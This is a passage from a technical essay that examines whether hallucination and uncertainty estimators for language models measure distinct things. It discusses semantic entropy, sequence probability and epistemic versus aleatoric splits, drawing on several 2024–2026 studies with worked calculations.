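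The scale's five dimensions are supposed to be distinguishable. Scores for factual accuracy and source reliability correlated at 0.72, but measurement error lowers that figure. The two accuracy statements correlated at 0.79 and the two source statements at 0.71. By the Spearman–Brown formula, which gives the reliability of a two-item score, the dimension scores have reliabilities of 2 × 0.79/1.79 = 0.88 and 2 × 0.71/1.71 = 0.83. Correcting for error with the formula given earlier yields a true correlation of about 0.84, so participants barely distinguished a chatbot's accuracy from the soundness of its sources. They distinguished accuracy from responsiveness to correction much better, with a corrected correlation of about 0.53. Each participant gave all their ratings on one form, so shared method variance may inflate all of these correlations.

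Müller and colleagues define the scale's construct as perceived reliability. They justify its name on the grounds that the System Usability Scale also records impressions, and that the statements describe typical signs of hallucination, such as invented sources. But users cannot report errors they do not notice, so a chatbot that is wrong in a convincing way will score well. Comparing this score with a detector's because both have "hallucination" in their names would be the jingle fallacy.

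The evidence so far covers how clear the statements are, how people responded to them and how the answers relate to one another. Müller and colleagues have not yet compared the scale with any objective count of errors, or with questionnaires about trust and usability. In the comparison with errors, they would rename or restructure the scale if its overall score correlated less than 0.20 with the share of claims that experts find to be true.

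## Which uncertainty estimators duplicate one another

Users of a language model often have no source document or expert to check an answer against. Uncertainty estimators need neither, because they use the model's own probabilities, its repeated answers or its assessment of its own answer. Dozens of these estimators exist, mostly under unrelated names, which invites the jangle fallacy, the assumption that measures with different names measure different things. If three estimators measure the same thing, a developer who sees all three flag an answer may mistake one piece of evidence for three.

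### What the estimators compute

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compares 46 estimators, taking their formulas from the code that calculates them rather than the papers that introduced them. The simplest is sequence probability. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and gives each a probability, and the product of these is the probability of the whole answer. The code takes the negative logarithm of this product, so a higher score means more uncertainty. If the four tokens of "It opened in 1890" have probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.324 and the score is −ln 0.324 = 1.13.

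Perplexity corrects for length by averaging over the tokens, which gives 1.13/4 = 0.28 for the four-token answer. (This is the logarithm of perplexity, which ranks answers identically.) The correction can reverse a ranking. A twelve-token answer in which every token has a probability of 0.9 scores 1.26 on sequence probability and 0.11 on perplexity, so it looks less certain than the four-token answer on the first score and more certain on the second.

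Both scores count a model's uncertainty about wording as well as its uncertainty about facts. Claim-conditioned probability tries to remove the uncertainty about wording. At each position it takes the ten most likely tokens, and a second model, trained to judge whether one text implies or contradicts another, compares them with the chosen token. Suppose the chosen token is "1890", with a probability of 0.5, and the alternatives include "1889" at 0.2 and "the" at 0.1. "1889" contradicts "1890", but "the" neither implies nor contradicts it, so the method drops "the" and the ratio is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2) = 0.71. The final score is the product of these ratios over all positions, with its sign reversed.

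Semantic entropy requires several answers to the same question. A second model groups answers that imply one another, and the score is the entropy of the groups, −Σ p ln p, where p is each group's share of the answers. The score is zero if all the answers mean the same thing and rises as their meanings diverge. CocoaMSP multiplies the sequence-probability score by the average dissimilarity between the sampled answers.

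The remaining two estimators rely on the model's judgement of its own answer. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "True" as the next token when shown its answer and asked whether it is true or false. Stated confidence is the model's reply when asked how sure it is, for example a percentage.

### Ten answers and three scores

Suppose ten sampled answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1. If each answer counts equally, the semantic entropy is

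−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats,

a nat being the unit of entropy with natural logarithms. There are two simpler ways to score the same groups. The disagreement rate is the share of answers outside the largest group, here 0.3, and the cluster count is the number of groups, here 3.

| Group sizes | Semantic entropy | Disagreement rate | Cluster count |
|---|---|---|---|
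| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 9, 1 | 0.33 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.80 | 0.3 | 3 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.28 | 0.6 | 4 |
| 5, 5 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 2 |

The first four cases rank in the same order on all three scores. Only the even split changes position, ranking above the 7, 2, 1 case on the disagreement rate and below it on the other two scores.

Entropy and disagreement rank questions alike so often because the size of the largest group limits how much the entropy can vary. If that group has seven of the ten answers, the other three can split in only three ways, and the entropy must lie between 0.61 and 0.94. The range is 0.50 to 0.64 when the largest group has eight answers, and 0.69 to 1.50 when it has five. The two scores must therefore rank questions almost identically when the model mostly repeats itself, and can differ much only when no answer dominates. With five samples instead of ten, they can't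 rank any two questions in opposite orders, and entropy only breaks some of the ties.

### Names that hide or invent a difference

Some estimators are the same formula under two names. The disagreement rate is called LabelProb in the software that Agnimo and colleagues used, and Max-Agree-Rate in *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Despite the name LabelProb, it involves no token probabilities.

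A less obvious pair is DegMat, from the same software, and the normalised average degree in the paper by Li and colleagues. Both average the dissimilarity between pairs of sampled answers, but DegMat also pairs each answer with itself, which gives a dissimilarity of zero. With ten samples, 10 of the 100 pairs are self-pairs, so if both scores use the same measure of similarity, DegMat is always 0.9 times the other and their rankings are identical.

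An estimator can also duplicate another in practice without sharing its formula. HUQ-MD combines perplexity with a measure of how unusual the answer's internal representation is. In Agnimo and colleagues' results, its average AUROC matched perplexity's to two decimal places on all four tasks, so the added measure seems to have made almost no difference.

The jingle fallacy is possible here too, because "semantic entropy" refers to two formulas, one that counts every sampled answer equally and one that weights each by its sequence probability. In the 7, 2, 1 example, suppose the answer that matches no other is short and has a probability of 0.05, while the other nine are long sentences with a probability of 0.001 each. The weighted formula gives the short answer 85% of the total weight, and the entropy is 0.51 instead of the 0.80 obtained by counting answers equally.

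P(True) has two versions. One uses the probability that the model's next token is "True", while the other is based on how many of ten sampled replies contain "True". They should estimate nearly the same quantity, but for Llama 2 13B on questions about things that don't exist, the next-token version had an AUROC of 0.61 and the counting version 0.33. One possible reason is that a reply such as "The proposed answer is True" counts in the second version but adds nothing to the first.

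### Forty-six estimators on four tasks

Agnimo and colleagues tested the estimators on four tasks. RAGTruth, the benchmark of answers based on supplied documents, has human labels, and any unsupported passage makes a response an error. A Llama model judged the other three:

- PreciseWikiQA has short factual questions drawn from Wikipedia.
- LongWiki has questions that call for long answers, scored by how many claims Wikipedia supports.
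- NonExistentRefusal has questions about invented things, which the model should decline to answer.

Each task had about 2,000 test questions. RAGTruth's labels apply to the original responses of particular models, so the researchers had to use some of those models. They chose Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B, all from 2023, and passed the original responses back through them to recover the token probabilities. The table shows the AUROC of selected scores, averaged over the three models.

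| Score | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token count | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| AttentionScore | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Sequence probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| CocoaMSP | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Perplexity | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
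| Cluster count | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| P(True) | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

The seven scores with the highest average AUROC were compared in pairs by how similarly they ranked the same responses. The rank correlations were averaged over the twelve combinations of task and model. Sequence probability, claim-conditioned probability and CocoaMSP all correlated with one another at 0.78 or more.

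The agreement among these three scores is weak evidence of convergent validity and better evidence of redundancy because, in Campbell and Fiske's terms, the scores share much of their method. Agnimo and colleagues find the agreement informative because the scores differ in construction, but the constructions overlap. CocoaMSP multiplies the sequence-probability score by a second factor. Even if the two factors were unrelated and varied equally on a logarithmic scale, CocoaMSP would still correlate with sequence probability at about 0.7. Claim-conditioned probability is less directly tied to the other two scores, but it starts from the same model's token probabilities for the same response.

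Two estimators that use the same inputs can duplicate each other on one dataset but not on another. Sequence probability and perplexity use the same token probabilities, but perplexity also divides by length, which lowers the AUROC on RAGTruth from 0.64 to 0.44. On LongWiki the division hardly matters for Llama 2 13B, because 99.45% of its usable responses ran to the 256-token limit. The two scores rank responses of equal length identically, and both had an AUROC of 0.59 for that model.

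Semantic entropy diverged from sequence probability even more. On RAGTruth with Mistral 7B, sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.76 and semantic entropy only 0.32. Noise would pull an AUROC towards 0.5, so semantic entropy must have reflected something that accompanied fewer hallucinations. Although both scores are called "uncertainty", sequence probability applies to the response that people labelled, while semantic entropy is calculated from ten new answers and describes the question.

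The ranking of the estimators barely carried over from one task to another. Kendall's tau is the share of estimator pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in the opposite order. For a fixed model, it averaged only 0.09 to 0.13 between tasks, which means that a pair kept its order only about 55% of the time. Rankings agreed more between models on the same task, with a tau of 0.71 on LongWiki, 0.66 on PreciseWikiQA, 0.34 on RAGTruth and 0.30 on NonExistentRefusal.

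The worst estimators were more consistent across combinations. Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a response's internal representation lies from typical ones, and a variant of it were each among the bottom five in 10 of the 12 combinations. The researchers suggest that a hallucinated response need not be unusual, since the model produces it in the same way as any other. If so, these scores measure familiarity, and there is little reason to call them uncertainty estimates.

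### How much is length?

AttentionScore uses attention weights, the numbers that govern how much a model draws on each token when processing another. It adds up a term for every token in the prompt and the response, so it tends to grow with length. Its rank correlation with the plain token count was 0.61, and in the table its AUROC stayed within 0.02 of the token count's on every task. AttentionScore may therefore be mostly a measure of token count.

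For Llama 2 13B on RAGTruth, token count was the best predictor of hallucination, with an AUROC of 0.75. The share of responses with a hallucination rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. Agnimo and colleagues therefore divided the responses into five length bands and recalculated the AUROCs within each. Token count's AUROC then averaged only 0.54 to 0.57. This drop was inevitable because responses in the same band differ little in length. It mainly confirms that the bands hold length roughly constant and so are useful for testing the other scores.

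With Mistral 7B, sequence probability and claim-conditioned probability kept AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.75 in all five length bands, so they contain information beyond length. With both Llama models, their AUROCs fell to around chance or below, so sequence probability's overall AUROC of 0.63 for Llama 2 13B seems to come mostly from length. AttentionScore's AUROC for Llama 2 13B ranged from 0.50 to 0.77 across the bands and was higher for longer responses, which is evidence against it measuring only length. However, length still varies somewhat within each band, and it can also bias the correctness labels.

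### Correlations in grading and in reasoning

Li and colleagues looked for the same kind of redundancy in a more constrained task, where models grade students' answers on a short scale. They used 14 exam and essay questions, 14 models and three prompt styles, and had each model grade each answer five times. Some of their 14 estimators used only the grades, while others compared the accompanying explanations.

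The estimators based on grades correlated strongly with one another, and so did those that used the same measure of similarity between explanations, with average correlations generally above 0.5. Some of this agreement is arithmetic, because entropy and disagreement cannot conflict when there are only five samples. Those two also performed almost equally well. When the researchers ranked the 14 estimators by AUROC in each setting, the entropy of the grades had the best average rank (4.71), followed by the disagreement rate (4.82).

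When the researchers applied the same entropy formula to groups of explanations instead of grades, it came last, with an average rank of 9.95. What they grouped mattered far more than which formula they used. Noise may explain part of the poor result, because this version was also the least stable as they added samples. With five long explanations, a sorting model has many chances to put two equivalent texts into different groups.

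These results, including those from 2023 models, may depend on how good the model is. In a case study, grade-based estimators did better for StableLM 2 1.6B, the weakest grader, while explanation-based ones did better for Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the stronger model's more coherent explanations.

Guo, Tsai and Lin (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Metrics for LLM Prompt Optimization*, found a similar pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B. They repeatedly rephrased maths and general-knowledge questions and sampled many chains of reasoning for each. Three scores based on token probabilities correlated highly with one another but hardly at all with the model's stated confidence. As with the hallucination metrics, the low correlation could mean that stated confidence captures a separate signal or that it is a poor measure.

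Guo and colleagues also compared the scores with two target quantities. The scores tracked the diversity of the model's answers fairly well, but had zero or negative correlations with "correctness uncertainty", the entropy of right and wrong outcomes. These correlations don't show that the scores fail to predict errors, because this entropy is highest when the model is right half the time and equally low at 90% and 10% accuracy. If a model's accuracy fell steadily from 90% to 10% as its answers became more scattered, diversity would predict the error rate perfectly, yet its correlation with correctness uncertainty could be zero.

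The result is also puzzling for StrategyQA, one of the two datasets, whose only answers are true and false. If a model answers "true" 70% of the time, it is right either 70% or 30% of the time, so the two entropies are equal. They could differ only if many replies were neither "true" nor "false". The study is therefore good evidence that these estimators measure answer diversity, but much weaker evidence that they cannot predict mistakes.

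### One uncertainty or several?

If a model has more than one kind of uncertainty, estimators might show low agreement without any of them being defective. In *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) looked for different kinds of uncertainty inside models. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's internal state whether its answer would be correct. They trained a separate probe for each of 16 question datasets, and each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of possible internal states.

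The directions for different datasets were nearly perpendicular, and a probe that worked on its own dataset usually performed close to chance on the others. The main exceptions were datasets on related subjects. Probes often transferred from one set of maths problems to another, and from one set of factual questions to another. Cohen and colleagues conclude that models encode several distinct types of uncertainty.

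The failure to transfer is stronger evidence for this than the angles are. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, and two probes can detect the same information along different directions. But the probes may also have failed to transfer because the researchers trained them on correctness. A probe for arithmetic may have learned to recognize hard sums, which would not help with questions about novelists. The probes for Llama 3.1 8B were also only moderately accurate, scoring between 58% and 76% at the best layer for each dataset.

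If there are several kinds of uncertainty, a developer who reports "the model's uncertainty" has to specify which one, and two estimators could disagree while each measures its own target well. The low tau between tasks is consistent with this idea, but also with the simpler explanation that the tasks label different faults, such as an unsupported sentence in a summary and a failure to decline a question.

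### What a high correlation leaves open

If two scores have a rank correlation of 0.78, about two fifths of the variation in one score's ranks is not linearly predictable from the other's, since 0.78 squared is 0.61. That remainder might be noise or the most useful part of the score.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, including 20 errors made with great confidence. Score A ranks those 20 as the safest answers. Score B ranks them as the riskiest and keeps the other 980 in the same order. The rank correlation between A and B is 0.88, but a reviewer with time to check only the 20 riskiest answers would catch all of these errors using B and none using A.

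The results for NonExistentRefusal contain a milder case. Claim-conditioned probability and CocoaMSP correlate at 0.78 or more on average, but for Llama 2 13B their AUROCs were 0.85 and 0.68, respectively. Dropping claim-conditioned probability as redundant would have meant losing a much better detector for that task. Averaging over twelve combinations can hide those in which two scores diverge.

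A low correlation with other scores doesn't show that a score is worth adding, because random numbers would also correlate weakly with them. Eccentricity, a measure of how much sampled answers contradict one another, correlated only weakly with the other six leading scores. It did well on PreciseWikiQA, with an AUROC of 0.74, but was worse than chance on RAGTruth, at 0.40. Two detectors with equal AUROCs aren't necessarily duplicates, because each may catch errors the other misses.

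To show that two scores are redundant, a researcher has to test the second score's incremental validity on answers that neither score was tuned on. Agnimo and colleagues did not run that test, and they caution that their correlations don't show whether combining scores would help. Their three correlated scores may therefore be redundant, and a developer could determine whether they are by using labelled examples from the intended task.

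### When a duplicate is worth having

If two scores turn out to be redundant, the computation they require is a good reason to choose between them. Sequence probability needs no further output once the model has answered. CocoaMSP needs ten more answers and a second model to compare them, yet both methods had an average AUROC of 0.64 over the four tasks. Claim-conditioned probability averaged 0.67 and needs no extra answers, only the second model's comparisons at each token. Agnimo and colleagues still prefer CocoaMSP and claim-conditioned probability when a user has enough computing power, because these two methods' rankings varied less from one setting to another.

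A duplicate estimator can be worth using if it needs less access to the model, even when it doesn't save compute. Many users of commercial models see only the text and cannot calculate sequence probability, which is why Li and colleagues restricted their benchmark to repeated answers. On PreciseWikiQA, the cluster count would be a good substitute, with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.71 for sequence probability. It also beat semantic entropy, which uses the same clusters but needs token probabilities as well. On NonExistentRefusal, however, the cluster count scored 0.45, slightly worse than chance, against 0.67 for sequence probability.

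## Whether metrics separate ignorance, ambiguity and error

A model's answers to a question may vary because the model lacks knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) or because the question has several acceptable answers (aleatoric uncertainty). More training could remove the first kind of variation but not the second. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, illustrate the difference with two medical questions. People with type 1 diabetes lack one hormone, insulin, so a model that names different hormones each time doesn't know the answer. Several drugs treat type 2 diabetes, so a model that names metformin once and a sulfonylurea the next time may know the subject well.

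If a model is uncertain because it lacks a fact, the user should look it up, but if it is uncertain because the question has several acceptable answers, any of them will do. A score called "epistemic uncertainty" is therefore useful only if it does not also rise with ambiguity. This property is called discriminant validity.

### Splitting the entropy

The standard way to separate the two kinds needs several models, usually copies of one network trained from different random starting points (an ensemble). Each model gives a probability distribution over the possible answers, and then

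total entropy = expected entropy + mutual information.

Total entropy is the entropy of the models' averaged distribution. Expected entropy is the average of their separate entropies and is used to estimate aleatoric uncertainty. Mutual information is total entropy minus expected entropy. It measures how much the models disagree and is used to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

Here are two models' predictions for two questions, each with two possible answers.

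| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Question B | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |

The averaged prediction is 0.5, 0.5 for both questions, so their total entropy is the same. The split counts all of the uncertainty about question A as ambiguity and about half of the uncertainty about question B as ignorance. But if question A has only one right answer, two models with no relevant knowledge could produce the same numbers. The formula also cannot give high values for both kinds of uncertainty at once. Total entropy cannot exceed 0.693 with two answers, so when the aleatoric part reaches that maximum, the epistemic part must be zero.

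### Correlated estimates

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested the split on image classifiers using ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They tried twelve ways of producing the varied predictions that the formula needs. For all twelve, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates had a rank correlation between 0.78 and 0.99 across images. They concluded that the two estimates mostly capture the same thing, which amounts to a failure of discriminant validity.

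Some correlation is inevitable, because ambiguous photographs are rarer in the training data, which raises the models' epistemic uncertainty about them. To find out how much, Mucsányi and colleagues compared disagreement among the people who labelled the images with epistemic estimates from a second formula, and found a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found that the entropy of an ordinary classifier and Mahalanobis distance correlated at only 0.15. Mahalanobis distance was unrelated to the human disagreement and was the best estimator for detecting corrupted images.

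The low correlation alone doesn't make this a good pair. Mahalanobis distance was the only method tuned on that type and severity of corruption, and it lost its lead when the corruption was one level more severe. Its counterpart for language models was among the worst predictors of hallucination in Agnimo and colleagues' comparison.

### Why correlation is a weak test

De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, argue that a correlation between estimates of ignorance and ambiguity does not show that the two have not been separated. If ambiguous images are also less familiar, accurate estimates of the two must correlate. They describe a high correlation on ImageNet as a sign of a well-calibrated model.

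The first point is right, but it doesn't explain why the correlation is so high. Independent errors only lower correlations, so good estimates of two quantities that correlate at 0.45 should not correlate at 0.78. The true correlation would have to be well above 0.45. It could be, because Mucsányi and colleagues got 0.45 from imperfect measures. If each measure had a reliability of 0.58, correcting for error would raise the figure to about 0.78. But if their epistemic measure also responded to ambiguity, 0.45 would be too high. Since nobody knows the true correlation, it makes sense to vary one quantity at a time and see which estimate changes.

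De Jong and colleagues add that experimenters must check both estimates each time, and they call the danger of not doing so the "total uncertainty trap". Suppose a developer reports the sum of the two uncertainties as the estimate of each. If the true quantities are independent and have equal variance, the sum correlates at 0.71 with each of them. Each estimate would then appear to track its own quantity, although the developer has not separated the two. A valid estimate must also stay constant when only the other quantity changes.

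The experiment manipulated the training data in two ways. Training on less data should raise epistemic uncertainty without changing aleatoric uncertainty, while shuffling some of the training labels should raise aleatoric uncertainty without changing epistemic uncertainty. Neither quantity is observable, so the fall in the models' accuracy served as a proxy for the one being manipulated. The table shows the size of the correlation between each estimate and that fall for three networks trained on ImageNet from scratch.

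| | Less training data | More shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic estimate | 0.974 | 0.015 |
| Aleatoric estimate | 0.947 | 0.999 |

The epistemic estimate responded only to the manipulation of epistemic uncertainty, while the aleatoric estimate responded to both manipulations. The reply therefore succeeds only for the epistemic estimate, but it shows that a test based on correlation alone could have led researchers to reject both.

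Even the good result needs some caution, because each of these correlations comes from a single run with four settings, and an estimate that rises and then falls could produce a correlation near zero. The estimates are also averages over a whole dataset, as de Jong and colleagues acknowledge. Mucsányi and colleagues correlated estimates for individual images, the level at which someone has to decide whether to consult an expert. An epistemic estimate could pass the dataset test and still be hard to distinguish from the aleatoric one on single images.

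A further test supports that worry. De Jong and colleagues left one class out of the training data and checked whether each estimate was higher for images of that class. Only the epistemic estimate should have been higher, but with ensembles the average AUROC was 0.741 for the epistemic estimate and 0.743 for the aleatoric one. The two estimates behaved so similarly that they left this test out of their overall index. They suggest that the networks represent unfamiliar images in much the same way as familiar ones. That would be a fault in the networks and not in the formula, but a user of the scores would still be misled.

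The separation also broke down when they fine-tuned three copies of one pretrained network instead of training from scratch. Each estimate then correlated at more than 0.9 with the quantity it should have been independent of. This is discouraging for work on language models, because few people can afford to train several from scratch.

### Two terms that fit language models badly

Both studies used classifiers with a fixed list of answers. According to *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026), Kirchhof and colleagues object that in open-ended conversation the classical definitions "contradict each other and lose their meaning". For example, the ambiguity of an unclear question is aleatoric because it lies in the question itself, but it should also be epistemic because a follow-up question can remove it. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* therefore separates three sources of uncertainty: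 ambiguous input, gaps in knowledge and randomness in how the model picks its words.

Researchers disagree about what kind of uncertainty is measured by semantic entropy, the entropy of the meanings of sampled answers. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) write in *Semantic Energy* that it reflects only aleatoric uncertainty, whereas Tomov and colleagues test it as an estimator of epistemic uncertainty.

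### What the output distribution leaves out

Most uncertainty estimators for language models use answers from one model rather than an ensemble. Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each, always giving the same right answer to the first and the same wrong answer to the second. Any formula based only on how much the answers vary must give both questions the same score.

Tomov and colleagues prove a more general version. They define epistemic uncertainty as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's distribution over answers, p, from the true distribution, p*. For any p over K answers, epistemic uncertainty is zero if p* equals p. If instead the only correct answer is the one with the lowest probability in p, that probability is at most 1/K, so epistemic uncertainty is at least ln K. Any score computed from p alone is the same in both cases.

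This proof rules out a guarantee for questions in general, but such a score can still predict errors across many questions. If each question has exactly one right answer, high entropy is conclusive because it means that no answer, including the right one, has a high probability. Low entropy is weaker evidence, and its value depends on how good the model is. Suppose a model puts at least 99% of its probability on one answer for 80% of questions. Whenever that answer is wrong, the right one has a probability of at most 0.01, so the loss (the negative natural logarithm of that probability) is at least 4.6. If the model's average loss over all questions is 0.5, at most 0.5/(4.6 × 0.8), or about 14%, of its confident answers can be wrong.

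Someone has to mark answers to find out the average loss, so this assurance comes from the model's record, not from the entropy. It is also an average over all subjects, so if the model has learned something false about one subject, all its confident answers on that subject could be wrong.

### Errors that a model repeats

Language models are often wrong even when all their sampled answers agree. Ma and colleagues looked at questions for which all the sampled answers had the same meaning, so that semantic entropy was zero. They report results for two models and two sets of questions, one Chinese and one English. The average precision of semantic entropy implies that between 14% and 44% of these unanimous answers were wrong, depending on the model and the question set. (For a score that never varies, average precision equals the share of positive cases, here the right answers.) The AUROC of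 semantic entropy on these questions was necessarily 0.5, which is chance level.

Their alternative, Semantic Energy, uses logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities. The conversion discards the logits' overall size, which may carry information about how familiar the material is. On the unanimous answers, Semantic Energy had an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.67. The proof by Tomov and colleagues does not cover Semantic Energy because the score uses more than p. But the gain is modest, and logits, like probabilities, reflect only what the model has learned.

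A pattern that usually holds in the training data may cause confident errors. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) created such a pattern in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*. They invented 20,000 people, each with a birth city, an employer and four other attributes, and trained small language models on descriptions of half of them. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute, much as a surname ending in "-kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. Otherwise, the attribute was random. Several hallucination detectors, including perplexity and a probe of the models' internal states, worked well when ρ was 0, but their AUROC was much lower when ρ was 0.9. The surname lets a model answer confidently about someone who wasn't in its training data, so its confidence no longer indicates that it has learned that person's attributes.

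This is strong evidence about the cause, because the training data contained no false statements and the researchers changed only the strength of the pattern. Models with up to a billion parameters were no more robust than smaller ones.

The evidence from ordinary models is less direct. Wang and colleagues gave SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, to GPT-5 and three open models, none newer than 2025. They measured how often the people and things named in a question appeared in the same Wikipedia articles as those in the model's answer. Where the overlap was larger, the models reported more confidence and repeated their answers more often. In the fifth of questions with the most overlap, most of the detectors they tried did barely better than chance on two of the open models. However, a strong association can also come from a true fact, and these questions may differ in other ways,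 so the experiment with invented people is needed to support the causal claim.

Another source of confident errors in long answers is that a model may elaborate on a false claim it has already written. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, tested whether semantic entropy detects these later claims. He took long answers from four Qwen3 models, checked the claims against the web and grouped the unsupported ones into runs.

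| Model size (parameters) | Semantic entropy, first false claim | Semantic entropy, later false claims | Number of first claims | Number of later claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.365 | 0.264 | 763 | 4,588 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.296 | 0.204 | 737 | 2,754 |
| 4 billion | 0.306 | 0.203 | 708 | 2,110 |
| 8 billion | 0.255 | 0.167 | 650 | 1,448 |

Semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on the later false claims, although these were nearly four times as numerous overall. This comparison doesn't establish Chakrabarti's claim that the detector is blind to them, because it includes only false claims. If true claims at the same point in an answer have even lower entropy, the detector could separate the two with a lower threshold there. The results do show that a single threshold for a whole answer will miss more of the later errors.

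### Uncertainty without error

Ambiguity can produce the opposite mistake, a high score for a good answer. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set has a single right answer. Another, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," accepts any of several answers. The third lacks a detail needed to answer it.

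They measured how much discarding the most uncertain answers improves the average quality of the rest, on a scale where 0 is random discarding and 1 is perfect discarding. The table gives averages over five models for four of their sixteen estimators. For the last column they mixed the incomplete questions with those that have one answer, and counted a reply to an incomplete question as correct only if it asked for clarification.

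| Estimator | One right answer | Several right answers | Incomplete questions mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| CocoaMSP | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

When a question had several right answers, the scores rose even if the model answered correctly. This is unavoidable for sequence probability. If a model spreads its probability equally over eight right answers, each has a probability of 1/8 and a score of ln 8, or 2.08, while a single answer with probability 1 scores 0. The models were about as accurate on these questions as on those with one right answer, and their answers were about as long, so neither greater ignorance nor longer answers explain the rise.

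The incomplete questions had the reverse effect. The models almost never asked for clarification. They settled on one interpretation and answered consistently, so their uncertainty scores were lower than for ordinary wrong answers. Goloburda and colleagues conclude that ambiguity in the question hides uncertainty, while having several right answers inflates it. A developer therefore cannot correct for both kinds of ambiguity by subtracting a fixed amount from the score.

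These opposite effects may explain a puzzling result in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026). The study tested whether six uncertainty estimators could identify ambiguous questions in the AmbigQA dataset, such as what it is called "when you mix up the letters of a word", to which both "anagram" and "dyslexia" are acceptable answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimators' AUROCs were only 0.54 to 0.55. Yet ambiguity clearly affected how the scores related to error, since the error rate rose steeply with semantic entropy on clear questions but hardly changed on ambiguous ones.

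Staliūnaitė and colleagues then added ambiguity labels, from people or a trained classifier, to the uncertainty scores. For some estimators, this improved error prediction by more than 10 points out of 100 on a measure like the one in the table above. The labels helped even on TriviaQA, which researchers usually treat as unambiguous although about 16% of its questions are underspecified. The ambiguity labels therefore have incremental validity over the uncertainty scores. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) proposes measuring ambiguity by generating plausible readings of the question instead of answers, so that the model's ignorance of the answer affects the estimate less.

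Tomov and colleagues report a larger failure. Semantic entropy ranked questions by epistemic uncertainty with an accuracy of 0.73 to 0.91 on TriviaQA, but only 0.52 to 0.59 on MAQA, whose questions have several right answers. As with AUROC, 0.5 is chance. They defined epistemic uncertainty as the divergence between the model's distribution of answers and the true one, which they estimated from how often Wikipedia mentions each answer. For the three components of the fire triangle, that gives about 35% for heat, 36% for fuel and 29% for oxygen. A model that always answers "heat" is always right, yet it counts as highly uncertain because it never gives the other two. The near-chance results therefore show that semantic entropy does not track this divergence on MAQA, but it may still predict mistakes. When Goloburda and colleagues accepted any right answer, it remained well above chance.

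### What an uncertainty score can claim

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*, argue that the mainstream estimators all measure how consistent a model is with itself. They exempt token-level entropy, ensembles and classifiers trained on correctness labels. They are right that the other estimators share a blind spot, but their data suggest that these estimators don't all measure the same thing. On a set of science questions, they compared the 10% that each method ranked most uncertain. The overlap between semantic entropy and P(True) implies that the two methods shared about 15% of their selections, while two random selections would share 10% on average.

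The safest claim about a score based on sampled answers is that it measures how much a model's answers vary under particular settings. With labelled data, a developer can also claim that higher scores go with more errors on a particular kind of question. Neither claim justifies concluding from a low score that the model knows the answer, or calling the score "epistemic" when nobody has tested it on questions with several right answers.

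Many developers would reply that they only want to catch errors, and that catching many is enough. As Cronbach and Meehl pointed out, a test can predict well even if nobody knows what it measures. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.77 on the full question sets that Ma and colleagues used, so it can save a reviewer a lot of work.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong. It varies its answer on 120 of the wrong ones and 200 of the right ones, and repeats itself on the rest. A reviewer who checks the 320 varied answers finds 60% of the errors by checking about a third of the answers. A score that only flags variation has an AUROC of 0.675 here. But 80 errors remain among the 680 answers that did not vary, and the score can't help the reviewer decide which of those to check first. If most of the 80 concern one subject on which the model has learned a misleading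 pattern, people who ask about that subject will get wrong answers with no warning.

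## How correctness labels and model judges bias the comparison

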